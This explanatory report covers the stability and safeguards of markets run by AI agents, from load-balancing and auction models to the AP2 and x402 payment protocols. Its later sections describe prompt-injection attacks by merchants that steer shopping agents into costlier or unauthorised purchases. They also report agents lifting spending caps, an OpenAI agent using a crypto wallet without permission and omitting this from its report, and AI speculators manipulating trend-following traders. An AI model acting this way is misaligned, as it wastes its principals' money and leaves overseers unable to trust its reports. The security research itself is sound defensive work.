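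| Minute | All reconsider | Half reconsider | One in ten reconsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 65 | 37 |
| 2 | 0 | 33 | 43 |
| 3 | 100 | 66 | 49 |
| 4 | 0 | 33 | 54 |
| 5 | 100 | 67 | 49 |

If every program reconsiders which machine to use each minute, they all move to the one that was less busy a minute ago, so one machine is always idle. If one in ten reconsiders each minute, the load on A eventually swings only between 47 and 53. But if the load reports were six minutes old instead of one, it would swing between about 28 and 72, because programs would keep moving to A for five minutes after it had become the busier machine.

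Errors can reduce the swings. Suppose each extra percentage point of load on A lowers the chance that a program picks A by *s* percentage points. Larger errors make *s* smaller. In the continuous model, if *s* is below 1, the loads settle however old the reports are. If *s* is 2, small swings grow once the reports are older than about 1.2 times the average interval between a program's decisions. However, when the two machines differ, larger errors also leave more programs on the worse one.

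In 1989 Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman simulated such populations. Depending on the delays and errors, the loads settled, oscillated without end or became chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start led to completely different loads later. The programs could also stay in a poor state for a very long time. For example, suppose programs gain from sharing a machine because they reuse each other's data. Each earns 4 if all of them use A and 7 if all of them use B, but a program alone on B earns 1. If they all start on A, no program gains by moving first. They would switch to B only if enough of them moved there by mistake to make it the better choice, which is less likely in a larger population.

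Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that limited information can undermine cooperation even among programs designed for one overall goal, so a company that owns all its agents can still have this problem. The information may also be false, as 柴田, 坂和 and colleagues point out in *拡張Hogg-Hubermanモデルの情報の不確かさがエージェントに及ぼす影響の分析*, which extends the Hogg-Huberman model. In a computing market, a provider could attract all the agents by reporting a busy machine as idle.

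In 1991 Hogg and Huberman found a way to restore stability. Their programs followed different strategies, and a reward system increased the number using whichever strategies did well. In the example above, when every other program goes to the idle machine, a program that goes to the busy machine has it to itself a minute later. Rewards would attract more programs to this contrarian strategy. With 20 contrarians among the 100 programs, the load on A would swing between 20 and 80, and with 50 it would stay at 50.

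Rewards can protect variety only if the population contains different strategies to reward, and agents built on the same few language models may not have them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten tuned forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The rewards also stop protecting variety once the loads are even, because all the strategies then earn the same.

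### What Spawn's prices did

Hogg and Huberman also helped build a real market to study these effects. The market, described in *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992), sold idle time on office workstations in second-price auctions. The researchers had reason to expect trouble because programs decide much faster than people and may be less diverse.

In the basic test, three large simulations competed for six machines. Each simulation received a steady income and split it among its subtasks, which bid all they had on the auction due to finish first. The three simulations received a total of 6 cents a second, so the average price on each machine should have been 1 cent a second. It was 0.98 cents, and it typically varied by about 13%. When another task doubled the total income in a similar test, the price doubled within a few auctions.

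Prices in Spawn were fairly stable, helped by the bidders' fixed total income, which meant that the amount they could spend did not depend on price forecasts. It also helped that no bidder tried to manipulate the market. Spawn had little protection against forged currency or cheating.

Prices were less even when each machine exchanged information with only four neighbours. On a simulated network of 16 machines, differences in the machines' total revenue fell to about 13% of the average after 25 auctions. With 64 machines, they were still about 25% after 50 auctions. Information about low prices in one corner of the network was slow to reach tasks in another.

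Waldspurger and colleagues also simulated repeated auctions of a single machine with three bidders, whose funds grew by $1, $2 and $3 per auction. This setup resembles the escalator auction of 1988. The price averaged $6, the sum of the three incomes, but it kept swinging between $3 and $8 even though demand never changed.

The swings arise because a bidder that has just won has little money left. Suppose the three have saved $2, $6 and $9, and each bids all its savings. The third wins and pays $6, which leaves it with $3. After they next receive income, they have $3, $8 and $6, so the second wins and also pays $6. After another round of income, they have $4, $4 and $9, and the price falls to $4. To avoid such swings, Waldspurger and colleagues proposed dropping the auction and dividing the machine's time in proportion to income.

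### Jobs that need several things at once

In all these examples, there was a price at which demand would equal supply, even if the market repeatedly failed to reach it. When a job needs several resources together, there may be no such price.

Suppose a provider has two identical machines. Arden's job needs both and is worth $10, and Birch's job needs one and is worth $6.

| Price per machine | Arden wants | Birch wants | Total demand |
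|---|---|---|---|
| below $5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| between $5 and $6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| above $6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two machines are for sale. Arden needs both and will pay $10 for the pair, while Birch will pay $6 for either one. No single price per machine makes the buyers want exactly two, because they want three below $5 and at most one above it. Software that raises the price when demand is too high and lowers it when demand is too low will keep crossing $5. Setting different prices for the two machines doesn't help, because keeping Birch from buying either would take at least $6 each, and Arden won't pay $12 for both. A combinatorial auction can sell Arden the pair, for $6 under VCG payments, but it has to consider the bundle as a whole.

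AI services often depend on one another in more complicated ways. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, give the example of a city's traffic alert, which needs street cameras, nearby processors and a model in the cloud, and is worthless once the vehicle has passed. They represent such needs as a dependency graph, a diagram of which services rely on which others. For each shared resource, they list all the final services that depend on it. Coordination is easiest when any two lists either have no services in common or are nested, with one containing the other, as they are when the graph branches like a tree.

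Suppose service 1 needs processor P, service 3 needs processor Q, and service 2 overlaps with both because it needs P and Q. Each processor can handle one job, and buyers offer $7, $10 and $7 for services 1, 2 and 3. A rule that serves the highest bid first sells service 2 for a total value of $10, although selling services 1 and 3 would be worth $14. A price of $6 per processor would still clear the market, because the first and third buyers would each pay $6 and the second would not pay $12 for both processors.

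As with Mirage's greedy rule, VCG payments don't keep bidders honest if the software uses this quick rule. If the first buyer bids $11 instead of its true value of $7, the rule sells services 1 and 3. Without the first buyer, the rule would have sold service 2 for $10. The first buyer pays that $10 minus the third buyer's winning bid of $7, which is $3. It therefore gains $4, whereas it would have gained nothing by bidding honestly.

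With a third overlap, there may be no clearing prices. Suppose three processors can each handle one job, and three services each need a different pair of processors. Each service is worth $10 to its buyer. Only one service can run, so one processor stands idle and its price should be zero. Each losing buyer needs the idle processor and one of the winner's two, so each of those two must cost at least $10 to keep the losers out. The winner would owe at least $20, which is more than the service is worth to it.

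In simulations with eight resources, the quick rule missed the best allocation in 14.7% of busy rounds when the graph had one overlap, and in none when it was a tree. Even in the worst of 2,000 rounds, the rule achieved 95.3% of the best possible value. Clearing prices existed in all 24,000 rounds on 60 graphs with relatively simple overlaps, but did not exist in about 8% of rounds on some more tangled graphs. Adding a single restriction, that two services in different organisations share a token budget, made results fall short in 14.4% of rounds on a tree where they had always been exact.

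Which graph had the larger price swings depended on load. At high load, prices typically varied by 12.6% of their average on the tree and 16.7% with the overlap, but at medium load they varied more on the tree. Lovén and colleagues also found that when a market adjusted prices step by step, participants could gain by lying even on the tree. Lying was profitable in 4% of runs at full capacity and in 94% when capacity was a tenth as large.

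The proposed remedy is an integrator, a company that manages the tangled part itself and sells a simple service to everyone else. The integrator restored exact results on the services it offered, but the market admitted about 19% less work at high load because the integrator had to hold capacity back. The mathematics applies to any market that fits the assumptions, but the simulations do not show how often real services overlap, because most of their graphs and jobs were invented.

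### Undercutting until the sellers fail

Language models can also disrupt a market that sells only one simple product. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms, each run by a copy of the same model. Every day for a year, the firms set prices and bought stock at $1 a unit. About 30 customers arrived on an average day, and each compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest of them. Firms started with $500, paid $2 a day in overheads and closed for good when they ran out of cash.

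When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash failed, as did 67% of those run by GPT-5.4. These firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then charged about 3.5 times cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and their average price was 1.94 times cost. These figures come from only three runs per setting, with 15 firms for each model.

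This is the opposite of the collusion in the earlier experiments, where agents kept prices high. Much of the difference probably comes from how customers responded to prices in each market. A seller that charged slightly more than its competitor kept some of its customers in Calvano and colleagues' market, but in Agent Bazaar it lost every customer who saw both prices.

The cost rules also made failure likely. According to the paper, a tax took 5% of each firm's cash every day, so a firm that sold exactly at cost would have gone broke in about 51 days. When customers compared all five firms, the cheapest could take every sale while the others ran out of money, even if nobody sold below cost. This may explain why more than 65% of firms failed in that setting with all three models, although every firm had instructions to price above cost. The experiment shows that agents from different companies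 can behave very differently under the same rules, but the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary shops.

Karten and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to keep the market stable. Its untrained competitors also benefited, and their survival rate rose from zero to 68%. During training, the other firms ran a fixed copy of the original model, so the result does not show how the trained model would perform against competitors that adapt to it.

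In Agent Bazaar's second market, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and an attacker controlled several of the sellers. It advertised poor cars as good ones. A poor car was worth $5,000, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one lost $25,000. After each purchase, the buyer could vote the seller up or down, and a seller's rating was the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When the rating of one of the attacker's sellers fell below 0.3, the attacker replaced that seller with one under a new name, whose rating started at 0.8.

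The buyers resisted the fraud fairly well. False sellers received less than 5% of all revenue when they made up three of the twelve sellers, and between 10% and 17%, depending on the buyers' model, when they made up nine. Lost trade may have been the greater harm, since buyers made about ten bids per round with three false sellers and six with nine. Some of that drop was unavoidable because only three honest sellers were left.

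Buyers did not fully use the information in the ratings. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores, while false sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. With six false sellers in the market, instructing buyers to check prices, ratings and descriptions against one another cut those sellers' revenue by about 30%. Starting new names at 0.8 also helped the attacker. Miller and Drexler described a similar weakness in negative reputation systems, which fail when people can easily create new identities. But a lower starting score would make it harder for honest newcomers to find customers.

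### Traders that follow the last move

In financial markets, prices can also swing because traders buy after a rise and sell after a fall. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) trained three kinds of agent on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. One kind was rewarded for steady returns, another for frequent trading and the third for following the trend. The trend-followers had the most periods of heavy loss, though these were short, while the frequent traders had the fewest but longest.

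These results describe the traders' own losses. The agents could not move prices or respond to one another, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them would cause a crash. The results also rely on one training run per configuration and on patterns read from graphs.

A companion paper models how trend-followers affect the price itself. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, describes the price change in each period as

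*r* = *β* × *D* + *η*

*D* is +1 if the price rose in the last period and −1 if it fell, and *η* is the effect of random news. If trend-followers dominate, *β* is positive and each move tends to continue. If traders who bet against the last move dominate, *β* is negative and moves tend to reverse.

Suppose news typically moves the price by 1% each period, and traders move it up or down by another 1%. If the traders follow trends, they push the price down by 1% after a fall, and it falls again unless good news outweighs their selling, which happens 16% of the time. A run of falls therefore lasts 6.3 periods on average. If the traders instead push the price up by 1% after a fall, a run lasts 1.2 periods on average. A typical price change is about 1.4% in both markets, so a regulator that measures only the size of price changes cannot tell them apart. It has to check whether one move predicts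 the next.

In the cryptocurrency data, the correlation between one price change and the next was between 0.010 and 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. In this example's market of trend-followers, it would be about 0.58. Falls of more than 2% came in slightly longer runs than chance would produce, but Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to alternating calm and turbulent periods. The two-year average could still hide short periods of strong trend-following.

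Aldridge also shows why traders seeking profit may not correct the trend. After a rise, the trend-followers are about to buy, so betting against them loses money on average, while joining them can be profitable. Market makers, who earn the gap between buying and selling prices, can absorb some of these trades, but in the model they all leave at once when too many traders have joined the trend. For example, if market makers can absorb 20 and leave when the joiners' capital reaches 100, they return only when it falls below 80. The market can therefore stay unstable even after the joiners' capital has fallen below the level at which the market makers left.

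Some speculators might create the trend on purpose. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and colleagues, studies AI speculators that plan several steps ahead. In its model, a few well-informed speculators buy together to push the price up, wait for trend-followers to push it higher, and then sell to them. Once the price is high, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others. Even so, planning algorithms learn to coordinate on price paths that benefit them, according to Goldstein's 2026 slides for a European Central Bank forum. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulation of investors who follow trends.

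The scheme works only with something that speculators can hold and sell later, such as reserved capacity for next month or compute futures. A GPU-hour cannot be held, because it is lost if nobody uses it. New futures markets could therefore expose computing to a form of manipulation that the old auctions for machine time did not face.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Flash Crash briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars, according to Wang and Saxena. A joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the selling pressure to one automated order for 75,000 futures contracts on a share index. The program executing the order sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

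That rule created a feedback loop. High-speed traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume without adding lasting buyers. If this doubled the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program would double its sales from 900 a minute to 1,800. Like the programs in Huberman and Hogg's model, it reacted to slightly old information, and its designers had misjudged what that information meant. Manipulation may also have contributed. American prosecutors later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders in the same market.

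Wang and Saxena tested how language-model agents might worsen such a crash. They measured how three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, traded a single position, then filled a simulated market with agents that made the same decisions. Without any attacker, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. In another test with 400 agents, a single fake headline crashed the market every time, because each agent sold its whole position in one order and the orders arrived almost together.

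The decisions came from real models, which makes the result more informative than a simulation with invented trading rules. But the agents' effect on the price depends on how much they hold and how many other buyers there are. Four hundred agents with small accounts would hardly move the shares of a large company. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because sellers who all react to a price fall in the same way will deepen it in almost any market. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts run by agents by September 2026.

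### How GPU prices have moved

Recorded GPU prices have changed a lot, but slowly. The H100 rental prices that BCG reported fell by about three quarters over nearly two years and then recovered a little. Such slow changes could simply mean that supply caught up with demand and then fell behind again. These few prices cannot show whether rental prices also swing from hour to hour.

Amazon's old Spot market had sudden price jumps, including one to $22.08 in 2016, but they are poor evidence of a crash among bidders because the market used a hidden reserve price. Spawn's 13% variation is a cleaner measurement, though it comes from cooperative programs on six machines.

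Most buyers of computing today could not produce the swings in Huberman and Hogg's model. They sign long contracts or accept posted prices, so they rarely reconsider which provider to use and seldom all respond to one signal. Agents that rent machines by the minute would reconsider far more often. If they all relied on an hourly price index, most of them could move to a cheap provider long before the index showed that the provider was full.

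## Rules and safeguards for markets of AI agents

A better payment rule protects only the auction that uses it. An owner banned from one marketplace can still open accounts in another, and a crash in one market can spread to others, so some researchers propose rules for the whole economy in which agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies such an economy by its origin and its boundary. The economy is intentional if somebody designed it, and emergent if it grew out of many separate decisions to use agents. It is permeable if it exchanges money and goods freely with the human economy, and impermeable if it does not.

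Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent, permeable economy by default, in which agents join existing markets. Their alternative is a "sandbox", a deliberately designed set of linked markets partly separated from the rest of the economy. One way to separate it is to have agents trade in credits that only they use, and to control the exchange of credits for money. Suppose each owner can exchange at most $1,000 worth of credits a day. If a bug gives an agent a million credits, the agent may outbid everyone inside the sandbox, but its owner still can't take out more than the daily limit.

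The same limit would hurt an honest provider that earns $50,000 a day in credits and has to pay its electricity bill in dollars. The paper acknowledges that a fully sealed sandbox would be useless. It adds that no single operator controls how permeable the economy is, since providers can leave a marketplace that limits exchange for one that doesn't. So far, the case for sandboxes rests only on argument, and the paper recommends pilots on small problems, such as a campus electricity grid or a city's delivery vehicles.

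### Equal budgets and unequal bidders

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent the same number of credits to bid for shared resources, such as processor time, data and priority slots. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an envy test for fairness. A division passes if nobody prefers another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Suppose Mara and Niko each start with 100 credits. Mara buys a nighttime GPU slot for 60 and Niko buys a daytime slot for 90. The division fails the test if Mara would rather have the daytime slot and 10 credits than the nighttime slot and 40.

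Extra identities do more damage here than in an ordinary auction because each one comes with free credits. The paper proposes requiring proof of personhood, a credential showing that each account belongs to a different human being. BrightID verifies people through their links to others it has already verified, and Worldcoin uses an iris scan. Either might stop Mara from inventing nine people, but she could still pay nine real people to use their credentials. If each budget buys $50 worth of GPU time and people will lend their credential for $5, she makes $45 on each. Companies, which can't hold such a credential, would need a separate rule.

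The design also lets members of a bidding ring pay each other in credits. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants want the same holiday accommodation, and the one that gives way receives credits from the other. A ring's side payment looks exactly the same. Suppose Mara would bid 60 credits for a slot, Niko 50, and everyone else at most 10. In a second-price auction, Mara would pay 50. If she pays Niko 20 to stay out, the slot costs her 30, made up of 10 in the auction and 20 to Niko. Together they keep 190 of their 200 credits instead of 150, so they can later outbid users who started with the same budgets. A ban on transfers would also prevent honest compensation, and a ring could still pay its members in dollars.

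Equal budgets do not make bidders equal, because a more capable agent may bid better, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, buyers with the stronger model paid about 12% less for the same item. At that rate, the stronger model could buy with 100 credits what the weaker model would need about 114 to buy. Those agents bargained, whereas a strategyproof auction should leave less room for skill. But people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, so an operator could not rely on users to report envy. The operator could give everyone the same agent, but then all the bidders might make the same mistakes at once.

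### Permission to spend

An agent also needs authority to spend its owner's money. The agoric design used expense accounts for this. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed form, which approves a particular order.

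Suppose Arden wants its agent to rent eight GPUs tonight for at most $100 while its staff are asleep. The table shows who signs each document and who checks it. The credential provider is the service that holds Arden's card details.

| Document | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Open mandates: eight GPUs, at most $100 | Arden's manager | GPU provider and credential provider |
| Order: eight GPUs, ten until six, $80 | GPU provider | GPU provider, against its latest version |
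| Closed checkout mandate | Arden's agent | GPU provider |
| Closed payment mandate | Arden's agent | Credential provider and payment processor |
| Receipts | GPU provider and payment processor | Whoever settles a dispute |

The manager signs on a "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary software with no language model. The open mandates name the agent's public key, so a thief who lacks the matching private key cannot use them. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the order, a short code that changes if the order changes, so a payment approved for one order will not work for another. If the manager is present for the purchase, they approve the closed mandates directly.

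### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

None of these checks cover how the agent decides what to buy. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early test of AP2, attacked that decision with prompt injection, planting text that misleads a model. Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model reads instructions and data as a single sequence of text (Chrome for Developers, 2026). AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent it and relies on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

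*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measured three attacks by a dishonest merchant on the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents use by default. In the first, text in a product listing got the agent to fetch another customer's payment details in 90% of trials. In the second, the agent built an order in 56% of trials that differed from what the customer had seen. In the third, the text gave no instruction and only made a claim about stock or about how two products were related. The agent switched to a more expensive item in 73.3% of trials, and the order still passed every check.

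This last attack worked on all seventeen Google models in the study. The study also tested two models from other companies, and the attack succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of them. Training can therefore apparently prevent the attack, but a customer cannot verify that an agent resists it.

Limits help only if somebody sets them. One of AP2's two sample agents leaves its list of limits empty, so the checking software finds no violations. That agent is for customers who approve the final order themselves, but a customer who sees a $48 item may not know that a suitable one cost $30. A $50 limit would not prevent the $48 purchase either.

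Louck and colleagues propose a defence that ties each request for payment details to the customer's session and compares the order with the listing. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchase. It cannot detect the third attack, so it asks the customer to confirm spending that the mandate did not authorise.

An attacker can also raise the limit itself. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to AP2, eight of them high-risk, and demonstrated this one with a customer who wants a camera for no more than $50:

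1. A software update loosens the rule by which a second agent compares the mandate with the customer's request.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its quotation gives a range of $50 to $80 without naming the payee.
3. The shopping agent copies this into the mandate, the second agent raises no objection, and the customer signs.
4. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, within the signed limit.

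Ordinary software can fix this by comparing the mandate with the customer's own limit and never letting a merchant's text raise that limit. Aviv and colleagues had to build their own test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. They show what can go wrong but don't estimate how often it happens.

### One payment for 248 deliveries

Coinbase released x402, a protocol for paying for single web requests, in May 2025. It had handled about 130 million transactions a year later, according to Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, although monthly volume had fallen since late 2025. A purchase works as follows:

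1. The agent requests something, such as a weather forecast, and the server replies with a price.
2. The agent signs a payment and repeats the request with the payment attached.
3. The server asks a facilitator, a payment service, to check the payment.
4. The facilitator submits it to a blockchain, which moves the money.
5. The server delivers the forecast.

In one common payment method, the agent's signature covers the payer, payee, amount, validity period and a single-use number, according to the technical reference of Fireblocks, a digital-asset company. Ling and colleagues point out that the signature does not cover what the agent is buying. A payment for one item can therefore unlock another at the same price unless the server checks which item was paid for.

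A server that delivers after step 3 saves time but may never receive the money. Circle, which issues the digital dollars used in most x402 payments, warns that passing its check does not guarantee payment, because its software examines the balance and the single-use number only at step 4. An agent with $1 could send $1 payments to twenty servers at once and pass every check, a weakness that the escalator auction of 1988 also had.

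Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, obtained a service 248 times from a live server with one payment. The server can prevent this by recording each payment, and what it was for, before delivering the service. Buyers can also lose money. On a test network, an outsider submitted a payment before the proper facilitator did, so the buyer paid but the server still demanded payment.

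The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026) describes three more flaws, all since repaired. One could have exposed the full balance of an agent that signed payments automatically. Programmers can fix errors like these once they find them, but no software update has yet removed prompt injection.

### Verified identity and deposits

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Most proposed safeguards deal with conflict, in which one participant harms another. Nearly all of them would fail to stop sellers that collude by learning to keep prices high without exchanging messages, because each seller can still belong to a known company, deliver what it sells and record every trade.

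Verifying identity is meant to stop sellers from using false names and cheats from returning under new ones. In Li and colleagues' tests of how agents pick x402 servers, the agents chose one of five fake sellers 60.2% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent carry a lasting identifier and signed credentials, such as a marketplace's confirmation of completed sales. The marketplace would have to check that the buyers in those sales were real.

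Identity checks slow newcomers down, cost them money and reduce privacy. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it, could limit the loss of privacy. For example, an agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget. Mirage showed that knowing who the bidders are does not prevent manipulation.

Deposits can deter phantom bids, abandoned purchases and substituted models, but they tie up money. A provider with 1,000 jobs under way and $100 deposited for each has $100,000 tied up, which costs $8,000 a year at 8% interest. If the market's operator keeps forfeited deposits, it profits from false accusations.

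Since 2020, Ethereum has required validators, who confirm transactions, to deposit at least 32 ether. They lose part of the deposit if they sign conflicting statements, and the two signatures prove the offence. Deposits for the quality of an AI agent's work would be harder to enforce, because a poor answer from a language model leaves no such proof.

### Spending limits and trading halts

Spending limits cap the losses from an agent's mistakes and from hidden instructions, as long as the agent cannot change the limits. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) describes tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten frontier models bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps.

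An agent may also find and use money it was not given. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that was updating a crypto trading app in June 2026 and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network. After failing to get free tokens, it used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but the model was not authorized to collect or spend them.

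The limit therefore belongs in the wallet or the payment service, and it should cover total spending as well as each purchase. Otherwise an agent with a limit of $10 per payment could make a thousand payments of $9. A strict limit also blocks good purchases. For example, if tonight's GPUs cost $101, Arden's job does not run. The evidence that limits work comes mainly from experiments, such as the negotiations in which software blocked Claude Sonnet 5's loss-making deals.

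Trading halts address feedback loops that move faster than people can react. Tomašev and colleagues propose that automated overseers flag suspicious activity, a second layer of software temporarily freeze accounts or transactions, and human experts decide the hardest cases. But automated oversight may not be enough. In an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the overseer agent had almost no effect on prices once the sellers were under pressure to raise margins.

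Ordinary financial markets offer better evidence on halts than on the other safeguards, but that evidence is mixed. During the crash of 6 May 2010, the futures exchange automatically paused trading in the index contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. China suspended its market-wide halt within a week of introducing it in January 2016, after the halt had closed the market early on two days. The regulator acknowledged that some investors had hurried to sell before trading stopped.

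Halting a computing market also wastes the computing time that the halt is meant to protect. A five-minute halt on 1,000 unrented GPUs loses 83 GPU-hours for good. An attacker might trigger a halt to keep rivals from bidding before a deadline. Letting existing rentals continue during a halt would reduce the damage.

### Transaction records and liability

Records help to settle disputes and expose dishonest operators. AP2's mandates and receipts let an investigator reconstruct what each party saw. But they do not help a customer whose agent buys something the customer did not approve, as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) notes. The records also have to come from someone other than the agent. The OpenAI model that used the wallet left the spending out of its report, according to Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*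 (2026).

Saved price histories were enough for outsiders to find signs of a hidden reserve price in Amazon's Spot market. But published records can also help cheats, as Mirage's list of past winners did, and they reduce privacy. *Hardening x402* (2026) notes that each payment request sends the seller and the facilitator an unencrypted web address, description and reason, any of which may contain a name or an e-mail address.

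Liability rules determine who pays when other safeguards fail, which gives that party a reason to prevent further failures. AP2 supplies evidence for assigning liability but leaves the assignment to others. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm, from a fault in the model to interactions among agents, and propose that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as one entity, much like a company. Such a group may have no money of its own, so the law would still need to name an owner or require insurance. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides responsibility for security among developers, deployers, providers and users. This division reflects what each party can prevent, but it also lets each blame the others.

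Card payments show that a clear liability rule is workable. American law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives banks a reason to detect fraud. But a purchase under a valid mandate may count as authorised even if a merchant's text misled the agent. Some losses are also too small to sue over. At a cent per request, the seller that delivered 248 times for one payment would have lost $2.47.

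### Open markets and central schedulers

Some of these rules may do more harm than good if open markets adapt better than designed ones. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single coordinator can process everyone's preferences. They cite a traffic-control study in which a planner directing most of the vehicles could not both give every participant a reason to join and withstand competition. In that study, total benefit was highest only with decentralised competition.

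The two payment protocols lend this view some support. By May 2026, x402 had handled 130 million transactions despite its flaws, while Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public deployment of the more elaborate AP2 to test. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body now standardising AP2, warns of the opposite danger, incompatible payment systems with different security rules.

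Competition also corrects only the failures that somebody notices. A seller that checks its accounts can discover unpaid deliveries and change its software. People with weaker agents may see no such evidence of a problem, and a customer whose agent never mentions a cheaper item sees none.

When one owner controls all the agents, a central scheduler may be safer than any market. It can rank jobs by their value to the owner without using payments, and there are no rival owners to collude or open false accounts. It can prevent herding by splitting jobs evenly between machines. But it needs good estimates of what each job is worth, and if it fails, everything stops at once. In Fradkin and Krishnan's small test, a central language model assigned tasks about as well as an auction did.

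People or agents in the same organisation may still misreport their needs or abilities if they compete with each other. Some of Google's engineering teams overstated their needs and hoarded machines, even though they worked for the same company. A scheduler that rewards agents for winning tasks would likewise give them a reason to exaggerate their abilities. A company can still use a scheduler internally and buy extra capacity on an outside market through one bidder. It then has one account and one budget on that market, and only one agent's spending to control.
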